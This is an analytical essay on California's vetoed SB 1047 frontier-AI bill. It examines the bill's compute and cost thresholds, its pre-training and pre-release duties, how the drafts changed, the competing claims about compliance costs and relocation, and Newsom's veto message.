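# California's SB 1047: what compliance would have cost AI developers, and whether it would have slowed them

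## What SB 1047 required, of whom and from when

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have regulated companies that train the largest AI models. They would have had to plan for catastrophic misuse or malfunction before training, test for it before use, and answer to the state's Attorney General if they failed to. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* shows that it was amended ten times between March and late August. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected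 to a law that picked out models by their size and cost. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces how that bill followed from the veto. Because SB 1047 never became law, every figure for its cost is an estimate.

### The coverage test

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights,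 took about 3.8 x 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

The final text that both houses passed (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that someone had trained further, counted as a new covered model if the original was covered and the extra training took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute on the day training started, so a company with its own data centre had to price its chips as if it had rented them.

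The main test's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 1.4 x 10^18 operations an hour if it runs at 40 per cent of a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so the model is covered. Below about $1.44 an hour, they cost less than $100 million and the model is not covered. The two thresholds were therefore close together in 2024, and as chips got cheaper the dollar threshold would have determined which models were covered. For fine-tunes, the $10 million floor would have made a difference only if the same chip rented for under 50 cents an hour.

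From 2027 the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), an existing state department, could have reset both compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have moved only with inflation. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, stresses that no agency could bring a fine-tune costing less than $10 million under the bill. The commentator Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, similarly concludes that the main compute threshold could exclude an expensive model but never bring in a cheap one. A start-up that spent $20 million training a model from scratch would have stayed outside the bill unless the legislature passed another law.

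Newsom objected to this feature. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law aimed at size could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. The first complaint is a fair one about safety, and GovOps could have only partly addressed it, because the $100 million floor would have remained. But it is an odd complaint to pair with fears for innovation, because the obvious remedy is to cover more companies.

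### Which companies it would have caught

In October 2024, a month after the veto, no model was publicly known to meet the test. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed none that its researchers believed exceeded 10^26 operations, and they expected the first in 2024 or 2025. The first was Grok 3, released in February 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates with high confidence that its training used 4.6 x 10^26 operations. xAI is the only company that published estimates clearly place within the bill's scope in 2025.

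The evidence for the other models is poor. Epoch's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 x 10^26, with a range of 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 that includes the threshold. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (6.4 x 10^25) and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training (5.2 x 10^25), are both below it. Where a developer has disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would mean GPT-4.5 was over the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and says only that each probably took more than 10^25.

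Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends in investment, hardware and the spread of compute across models to project about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80. A July 2026 copy of a summary on Epoch AI's website still lists Grok 4, at roughly 5 x 10^26, as the largest known training run. The website also reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Both can be true only if developers have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute. At that growth rate, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI very likely each have at least one covered model by 2026, and Meta likely does too.

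Epoch's projected counts are not direct estimates of how many models the bill would have covered. They include developers worldwide and ignore the dollar condition, which some of the cheaper runs near 10^26 would no longer meet as prices fell. The largest runs would still meet it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each, even when it spreads the cost of the hardware over the training period instead of using rental prices. In the other direction, the counts omit models that a company trains but never announces, which the bill covered. They also omit further training of existing models, and that omission could matter a good deal.

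### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent growth in training has come after the initial stage of training on large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The enrolled text does not make clear whether a large run of this sort would have created a new covered model.

Reinforcement learning on a model that was already covered arguably counted as fine-tuning, which the bill defined as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Problems and scores new to the model look like additional data, and the bill's closing provisions required courts to construe it liberally. A developer could answer that the model learns from its own attempts and not from a data set, or that the first stage and the reinforcement learning are one continuous training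 of one model. The second argument is plausible for a model not yet released, but much weaker for an upgrade built months later on a model already in service. The better reading is that such an upgrade was a new covered model if it took 3 x 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, and that the duties required before training applied again before the upgrade run began.

A base model trained with less than 10^26 operations could have become a covered model only if its later training counted toward the total, because the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to further training of models that were already covered. The bill referred to the computing power used to train the model and had no rule on which stages to count, but the ordinary meaning of that phrase includes all of them. A base model the size of GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 x 10^25 operations to train, would have needed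 another 6.2 x 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to reach the threshold. This would have mattered for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, but there are no estimates of their training compute. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one model (DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance), so the number of covered models under the bill could have been well above Epoch's projections even if the number of companies was the same.

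### The duties and their dates

The duties aimed to prevent "critical harm" that a model caused or materially enabled. This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; or other harm of comparable gravity. A model did not meet this test by merely repeating information that an ordinary person could get from other sources.

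The bill had no urgency clause (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024, heading), so under California's usual rule it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The table marks whether each duty is gating, meaning that a developer must finish it before training, using or releasing a model. The other duties can run alongside that work. Section numbers refer to the Business and Professions Code.

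| Duty | Section | From | Gating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections for the model | 22603(a)(1) | 2025 | Yes, before training |
| Ability to shut the model down fully | 22603(a)(2) | 2025 | Yes, before training |
| Written safety and security protocol | 22603(a)(3) | 2025 | Yes, before training |
| Senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol | 22603(a)(4) | 2025 | Yes, before training, then continuing |
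| Keeping the protocol on file; yearly review of it | 22603(a)(5)–(6) | 2025 | No |
| Publishing a redacted protocol and sending it to the Attorney General | 22603(a)(7) | 2025 | Yes, before training; updates within 30 days of a material change |
| Reasonable care to take other appropriate measures | 22603(a)(8) | 2025 | Yes, before training, then continuing |
| Assessing whether the model could cause critical harm | 22603(b)(1) | 2025 | Yes, before use or release |
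| Recording tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | 22603(b)(2) | 2025 | Yes, "as and when reasonably possible" |
| Safeguards against critical harm | 22603(b)(3) | 2025 | Yes, before use or release |
| Making the model's actions traceable to it | 22603(b)(4) | 2025 | Yes, before use or release |
| No use or release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 22603(c) | 2025 | Yes, a standing ban |
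| Yearly re-evaluation of procedures and safeguards | 22603(d) | 2025 | No |
| Yearly audit by an outside auditor | 22603(e) | 2026 | No |
| Statement of compliance to the Attorney General | 22603(f), (h) | 2025 | No: within 30 days after first use or release, then yearly |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | 22603(g) | 2025 | No |
| Identity checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a covered model | 22604 | 2025 | Falls on the cloud provider |
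| Whistleblower protection and an anonymous internal channel | 22607 | 2025 | No |

"Use" in the middle rows includes a developer's internal use. The second set of requirements had to be met before a developer used the model for anything other than training it, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with the law. A company that used a new model to write the company's own software would have had to meet them perhaps months before any customer saw the product.

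The main civil penalty, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, would have applied only from 1 January 2026. GovOps would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue its new thresholds, binding rules for auditors and guidance on preventing critical harm. Developers would have had to consider that guidance but could have chosen not to follow it.

xAI released Grok 3, the first model over the bill's threshold, in February 2025, so its training must have begun in 2024. Had Newsom signed the bill, the duties required before training would have taken effect too late for that run, but xAI would have had to meet the duties required before release within weeks of their taking effect.

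None of the requirements in the table involved approval by a state official, and the bill had no licence or waiting period. A developer that had done the work in the gating rows could start a training run or release a model the same day. The first document it had to send the state about a particular model's risks was the statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior and due within 30 days after the model was put into use. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted protocol at any time, but could stop a release only by suing and getting an injunction from a judge.

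### Money, delay and deterrence

A duty can burden a developer in three ways, which people who argued about SB 1047 often confused. The most obvious is spending on salaries, auditors' fees and security equipment. Only spending beyond what the company would have spent anyway counts as a cost of the law.

Delay means time added to a training run or a launch. A duty can cause it directly only if a company must meet that duty before training or launching a model, and only if the required work takes longer than the company's other preparations. If a laboratory already spends six weeks testing a model before launch, and the bill's tests take four weeks and run in parallel, they add no delay, however much they cost. Companies can also spend more money to save time, by hiring more testers.

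Deterrence is harder to measure. A company might hold a model back, or decline to publish its weights, because it cannot tell in advance which risks a court would later consider unreasonable. That decision doesn't appear on any invoice, and the company may never disclose it. Deterrence comes mainly from the open-ended standards in the table (reasonable care, appropriate safeguards, unreasonable risk), so the number of duties is a poor measure of it.

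### What changed between drafts

Many of the best-known objections to SB 1047 concern wording that the legislature had removed by the time it voted. Two committee reports describe earlier versions of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report covers the draft of 20 March, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) covers the version that committee considered on 18 June.

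Under the March draft, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability." If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Later drafts called this the limited duty exemption. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place and could not train the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

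| Matter | Earlier drafts | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | March: 10^26 operations, or similar performance on benchmarks; no dollar test | 10^26 operations and $100 million; $10 million floor for fine-tunes |
| Limited duty exemption | March: most duties lifted if the developer certified the model safe | None (gone in June); every covered model carries every duty |
| Starting a training run | March: forbidden while an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed once the preparations are in place |
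| State body | Frontier Model Division, a new office to review certifications and accredit auditors | No division; GovOps issues rules and guidance, with a nine-member board to approve them |
| Standard of conduct | June: "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside check | June: from 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate |
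| Penalties | Perjury; civil penalties for any violation, up to 10 per cent of development cost excluding labour (30 per cent for repeats) | No perjury clause; those penalties only for actual harm or imminent risk, as a share of training compute cost |

Most of the last-minute changes came in a single package in August, after talks with industry. Calvin's account comes from a sponsor with an interest in making the bill look mild, but a summary by Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site, lists the same main changes, and the enrolled text contains them. One change that drew little attention let developers specify their tests later. The earlier version required them to do so before training began, while the amended version required them to describe a testing procedure at that stage and record the particular tests only before use or release.

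Of the changes to the bill, dropping the auditor's certificate probably did the most to reduce possible delays. Under the draft before the committee in June, from 2028 a developer could not have used or released a covered model without a certificate from an auditor accredited by a state office. A shortage of accredited auditors, or one slow auditor, could have held up a launch. The committee said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was true in the sense that no official would have signed off on a model, but it describes the enrolled text better than the draft.

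Some of the amendments made the bill stricter, though the usual account is that each one weakened it. With the exemption gone, a developer confident that its model was harmless still had to write the protocol, run the assessment and pay for the audit. The outside check could no longer block a release, but it would have begun two years sooner. The August package also required developers to publish the protocol and the audit report, with redactions, where earlier drafts had sent them to the Frontier Model Division. These changes added some expense, while removing the certificate and the bar on starting a training run eliminated two of the likeliest sources of delay. The effect on deterrence is less clear. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day in negligence cases, and a company's lawyers would have found it more familiar than "reasonable assurance", but no court had ever applied it to the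 training of an AI model.

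## What each side said the bill would cost

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that complying with it would be expensive and would slow AI development. Supporters answered that the large laboratories already did most of what the bill required. Neither side is known to have published an estimate of how much money or time a single developer would have needed to comply.

Trade associations led the opposition at first. Ben Golombek spoke against the bill for the California Chamber of Commerce at a Senate hearing on 23 April 2024, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) June list of registered opponents included fuel retailers and land-title companies but no AI laboratory. Google, Meta and OpenAI later opposed the bill. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial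 California AI bill* (2024), they feared it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

Most of the remaining opposition came in August. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. OpenAI (2024) quoted her in its letter to him two weeks later, and noted that Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, also asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

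Two documents opposing the bill were written as analyses: Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) and Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*. The first is a consultancy's slide report, posted on a California Chamber of Commerce website, and relies on an article that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in June.

Anthropic wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it (Anthropic, 2024). It wrote to Newsom in August, after the amendments (Anthropic, 2024).

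The bill changed repeatedly during the debate, so the table pairs each claim with the draft current at the time, based on BillSponsor's list of amendment dates.

| Who | Date in 2024 | Draft in print | Claim about cost or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce (in CalMatters) | 23 April | 16 April | Compliance costs and liability discourage innovation |
| Scott Wiener (in CalMatters) | 23 April | 16 April | Companies already do this kind of testing |
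| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | 18 June | 5 June, plus its own amendments | "Not onerous" |
| Andreessen Horowitz (in Encina Advisors) | 19 June | 5 June | Thresholds are unclear and will catch start-ups |
| Context Fund | July or later | 3 July | Slower science and "developer flight" |
| Anthropic | 23 July | 3 July | Possibly burdensome rules, enforced too early |
| Zoe Lofgren (in OpenAI) | 7 August | 3 July | Companies may incorporate elsewhere or withhold models |
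| Encina Advisors | 12 August | 3 July | Closures and relocation |
| OpenAI | 21 August | 19 August | Slower innovation, engineers leaving |
| Anthropic | 21 August | 19 August | "A feasible compliance burden" |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 22 August | 19 August | Would "stifle" advances in AI |

Researchers were also divided. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Wiener told the April hearing that two of the most cited researchers in machine learning supported the bill. These researchers' expertise is much more relevant to how dangerous the models might become than to what an audit costs.

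### Spending on compliance

Opponents argued that the bill's vagueness would raise compliance costs. Golombek complained that terms such as "positive safety determination" (the original name of the limited duty exemption) and "hazardous capability" left the chamber's members in great uncertainty. In June the chamber wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade groups that the bill "creates significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs". This is reasonable up to a point, because a company that cannot tell what a rule demands will pay lawyers to interpret it and then do more than it requires to be safe. But the legislature removed both terms in June, and the coalition never said how high the costs would be.

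Wiener replied at the April hearing that companies already used the methods he had in mind, such as red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. He wanted all of them to use these methods, and to do so reasonably well. The Assembly privacy committee made the same argument in June. It called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only above $100 million of computing power, a developer had to be able to shut down only the models it controlled, and the risk assessments resembled "procedures these developers already claim to implement". But for a laboratory that had announced a safety policy and was not carrying it out, the bill would have added the full cost of that policy.

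OpenAI's letter unintentionally helps the supporters' case on cost. The company wrote that it backed the bill's safety goals and that the federal government's voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". It did not name any duty in the bill that would be expensive to meet. If OpenAI was already doing the work, its extra spending would have been modest, and its objection must rest on something else. Much of the letter is about which level of government should regulate AI.

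Of these developers, only Anthropic described the burden from experience, and its position changed over the summer. In July it reported that it had applied its own frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It still did not support the July draft, mainly because the state could have sued a developer for large penalties over the contents of its safety plan before any harm occurred, relying partly on guidance that no agency had yet written. By 21 August the legislature had dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He judged that it "likely presents a feasible compliance burden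 for companies like ours" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said the company was not certain of this. He still worried about audits, injunctions and the deadline for reporting incidents, but expected the burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

The August amendments that Amodei welcomed concerned enforcement more than the amount of safety work, which implies that Anthropic had mainly feared a state agency second-guessing the work, and much less the work itself. Anthropic judged the burden feasible "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", a condition that people who quote the judgment tend to leave out. It thought the money would be well spent, but the amount could still be large. Anthropic's July letter gives a sense of the labour involved. The company's leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and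 refining the policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities.

Anthropic was also close to the best case for compliance costs, because it had already written and paid for a policy similar to the bill's safety and security protocol. A law like that costs such a company less than it costs its rivals. Amodei pointed out that some developers had no such policy and that others were vague about theirs. For them, "feasible" compliance might have been more expensive.

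Encina gives the most numbers, but none of them is a compliance cost. It counts 3,496 workplaces in California in 2023, with 111,259 employees, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These are totals for an entire census category, research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences other than nanotechnology and biotechnology. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, as Encina notes, but also a great deal of research unrelated to frontier AI. Encina does not estimate what share of the category would shrink or leave, and concedes that the loss is hard to quantify. Some of its arithmetic is also careless, such as describing a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per cent, when it is 132 per cent.

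Small companies featured heavily in the opposition, although the $100 million threshold excluded nearly all of them. Andreessen Horowitz asked whether that sum included data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs. The draft at the time already settled most of this, because it counted only the computing power used to train the model, priced at cloud rates. The firm's question about how to treat a fine-tune of someone else's model was stronger, and the legislature settled it in August with the $10 million floor. On 12 August, Encina was still citing all these questions as evidence that start-ups could not know whether the bill covered them.

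The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the bill favoured the largest existing models and products built on them, and would therefore lead to fewer new models from challengers. A fixed cost does weigh more on a newcomer than on Google, but few newcomers can spend $100 million on computing power for one model, and the complaint only has force if compliance costs are large next to that sum. Wiener offered Imbue as a counter-example, telling senators that the start-up would be subject to the bill and supported it without qualification. He must have been thinking of Imbue's future models, or of the April draft's extra rule for systems of similar capability, since nobody knew of a model over the compute threshold even six months later.

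### Slower development

OpenAI wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" but did not say which duty would cause this. The phrase could mean that a lab would release its next model a few weeks late, that fewer people would start AI companies, or that outside researchers would lose access to good models. Only the first is the kind of delay that matters for a gating duty.

The US Chamber wrote that the bill would "stifle" advances in AI. It argued that a patchwork of regulations, together with requirements that might be impossible to meet, could hinder the use of open-source models and discourage small businesses and start-ups from building AI tools with them. Context Fund predicted that the July draft would slow science in California by "heavily restricting access to the best models", because developers would stop publishing weights that others could modify. Both arguments are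 about open-weight models, and they could be correct even if the bill never delayed a training run.

Only the California Chamber claimed that the bill would stop developers completely. It argued that a developer could not qualify for the limited duty exemption without testing the model, could not test the model without training it, and could not train it without the exemption. The Assembly committee quoted this "catch-22" and removed the exemption, so the objection in that form does not apply to the enrolled text.

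Among the bill's supporters, Wiener told senators that he had left out a licence requirement, which some people had wanted and which would have meant government approval before any release. That removed one obvious source of delay, but he did not estimate how long the required testing would take. Anthropic came closest to saying whether the bill would slow developers. Amodei wrote that the company's fears that the bill might hinder innovation in a fast-moving field were "greatly reduced in the amended version".

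The US Chamber's letter cited McKinsey's estimate that generative AI might add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. A gain that large is a reason to care whether a law slows AI down, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 would have done so, because nobody estimated what fraction of the gain the bill would have put at risk.

### Liability

Golombek objected that developers would be held responsible for failing to block every conceivable harmful use, even after a third party had "jailbroken" a model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). Encina argued that a developer might never be able to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk, because researchers in 2023 had built an automated attack that got ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and other models to produce objectionable content. Context Fund warned of criminal liability for signing a false statement about a model. That liability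 depended on a perjury provision that is not in the enrolled text.

Anthropic listed liability among the bill's main benefits. Amodei wrote that the bill clarified existing law so that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, with its exposure depending on how good its safety plan was. Supporters hoped the threat of liability would change what developers built and released, and opponents expected the changes to go too far. Knowing how much developers would spend on compliance would not have settled that disagreement.

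### Leaving California

Encina made the boldest forecast of an exodus, predicting that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or move out of state. Context Fund thought developers were likely to leave. Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". OpenAI quoted her with approval and added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave.

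A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept selling to Californians would have had the same duties under the bill. The draft before the Assembly committee in June defined a developer as any person who performed the initial training of a covered model, with no condition on where that person was based. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the final version would have covered any company doing business in California that met the other requirements. Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved even less, since many companies based in California are already incorporated in Delaware.

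The law would still have applied to a company that moved to another state, which Encina's argument overlooks. Encina suggests that other states would attract Californian companies because they already have clusters of AI firms and would be cheaper to move to than foreign countries. The best argument for staying is also in Encina's slides. Start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of all the money that investors put into AI start-ups worldwide.

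Lofgren's other possibility, withholding models from California, makes more sense. But a company that stayed in San Francisco would still have been covered, because the bill's duties began with training and applied to internal use. To avoid the law, a developer would have had to give up both its Californian operations and its customers in a state of about 39 million people. That would have been worth doing only if compliance cost more than the developer's whole Californian business was worth, and no opponent tried to show that it would.

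A company that moved could also have challenged the law in court, with uncertain prospects. The US Constitution limits how far one state may regulate conduct in another, and the company could have argued that California exceeded that limit by imposing duties on a training run in Texas. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

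None of the four forecasters named a company that intended to leave California, or cited a survey or an earlier law that had driven AI developers away. OpenAI did not say it would leave. Three of the four were writing about the July draft, and OpenAI quoted Lofgren's warning two days after the legislature amended the text she was warning about.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), California's fiscal adviser, later reviewed a different proposal, which would create a state commission to oversee frontier AI companies. It wrote that companies could change their research or investment in California in response, but that whether they would was "uncertain". A weaker version of the relocation argument remains plausible. Founders choosing where to start a company might take a law like SB 1047 as a sign of what the legislature will do next and settle elsewhere, even though SB 1047 would still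 have applied to them. Their decisions would be very hard to observe, and nobody produced evidence either way.

### What the state would have spent

The state would have had costs separate from the developers'. *SB 1047* would have required yearly regulations from GovOps, a board to approve them, and a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. It would also have given the Attorney General a new law to enforce. The Assembly privacy committee did not estimate these costs. Under fiscal effect, it wrote that the bill was "keyed fiscal", meaning that it affected state finances and had to go through an appropriations committee.

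The appropriations committees' analyses, issued on 3 May, 16 May and 5 August, are the place to look for the state's own cost estimate. All three predate the August amendments, so any estimate in them would include the cost of the Frontier Model Division, which is not in the enrolled bill. Appropriations analyses also mainly cover public money rather than developers' costs.

Estimates for later proposals give a rough idea of scale. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, puts the Justice Department's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. The Legislative Analyst estimated that the commission in the 2026 measure would have cost tens of millions a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally have covered that cost.

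The state could have passed its costs on to developers only through fees. Under the June draft, the Frontier Model Division would have charged developers enough to cover its reasonable expenses. If, for illustration, it had spent $10 million a year and only five companies had split that cost equally, each would have paid $2 million a year, or 2 per cent of the compute cost of the cheapest possible covered model.

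### The veto message

Newsom's veto message does not claim that complying with SB 1047 would be expensive, that it would delay any model, or that a company would leave. His reasons are still often taken as an official finding that the bill was too burdensome. Michigan Public (2024) reported him as noting that the bill's requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies, but the word "burden" does not appear in his message.

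Governor Newsom's veto message contains three remarks that come closest to a claim that SB 1047 would harm innovation. He complained about its strict standards for basic functions. He warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but that sentence is mainly about the danger of small models and does not explain how innovation would be curtailed. He closed by hoping to protect the public without "unnecessarily thwarting" the technology's promise. Newsom was worried about innovation, but in these remarks he did not identify a duty that would have harmed it.

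Newsom cited costs and delays when he vetoed other bills that session, as shown in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), which collects his messages on Senate bills. On 20 September he rejected a bill on medical reviews in workers' compensation partly because it might delay treatment and cause "increased administrative costs to private employers". The same day he vetoed SB 892, which would have set a standard for the state's purchases of automated decision systems, citing implementation delays, higher expenses and new costs to the state budget. Several other messages mention little besides the budget. His message on SB 1047 mentions neither private compliance costs nor the budget. Veto messages are short political documents, and he may have left out some of his reasons, but this one is poor evidence that he thought the bill expensive.

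OpenAI had argued that regulating frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Newsom disagreed with people who saw no role for California, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, which would have cost them money too, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences.

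He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina gives the same count from a *Forbes* list of promising privately held companies, so it excludes Google and Meta. The figure shows how much California had at stake in AI generally, but it is a poor guide to how many companies would have had to comply.

In a press release from his California Senate District 11 office, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. The evidence Newsom had found missing was an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Newsom did not ask for or offer an estimate of what the bill would cost developers.

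## Duties before training began

By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already begun most of the work required by section 22603(a), which listed eight duties that a developer would have had to meet before it started training a covered model. Meta and xAI had more left to do. Security could have cost more than the other seven duties together, and it was the most likely to delay a training run.

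### What the eight duties required

The first duty listed in the final text, as the California Legislature passed it, was to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modification of it. These had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these threats as adversaries with great expertise and resources who combine several kinds of attack, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, which in practice mostly means the intelligence services of large states.

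The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run and every copy and derivative of the model under its control. When doing so, it had to consider whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left the developer to set the conditions for a shutdown in its protocol.

The shutdown duty alarmed people who release open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build the switch into the model itself, according to the California Legislature's June committee report. The committee rewrote the definition of a shutdown so that the switch could be in the hardware, and exempted derivatives outside the developer's control. Its definition still listed "a covered model" whether or not the developer controlled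 it, and the enrolled text limited this to models the developer controlled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, therefore concludes that developers had no duty to shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people were running.

The longest item was the written safety and security protocol. It had to:

- (A) set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
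- (B) state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or an outsider to check readily whether the developer had followed them;
- (C) identify a procedure for testing the model and its derivatives;
- (D) describe how the tests assess the risks of later modifications;
- (E) describe how the tests deal with the possibility that the model itself helps to make such modifications, or to create another covered model;
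- (F) describe how the developer will meet its obligations under the law;
- (G) describe how it will put the safeguards in place;
- (H) describe when it would carry out a full shutdown;
- (I) describe how it may change the protocol.

Items F and G overlap almost completely, and a competent lawyer would have answered both in the same few pages. The bill called for a "written and separate" protocol. "Separate" probably means a standalone document rather than part of another company policy, because the definition refers to protocols for managing "covered models" in the plural. On that reading, a developer would have written one protocol and reused it, though the phrase could also be read as requiring a new document for every model.

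The other duties were lighter. The developer had to implement the protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance by employees and contractors. It had to keep the full text for as long as the model was available plus five years, and review it annually against the model's capabilities and industry practice. It could redact the published copy only as far as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The eighth duty was a catch-all that required reasonable care to take "other appropriate measures", and only a court could have settled its limits.

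### What the laboratories already had

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic listed four companies with frameworks similar in spirit to the protocol: itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. It also noted that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such frameworks. The 16 included Meta and xAI, and the deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

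| Company | In September 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, first version (September 2023) | Eight more versions by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, trial version (December 2023) | Second version in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), due to take full effect by early 2025 | Revised in February and September 2025 |
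| Meta | None published | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) |
| xAI | None published | Draft in February 2025, Risk Management Framework that August |

SB 1047 would have required Meta and xAI to have a protocol before starting any covered training run after 1 January 2025. Each company published its first such document only a few weeks after that date anyway, so the law would have changed the document's contents and legal force much more than its date.

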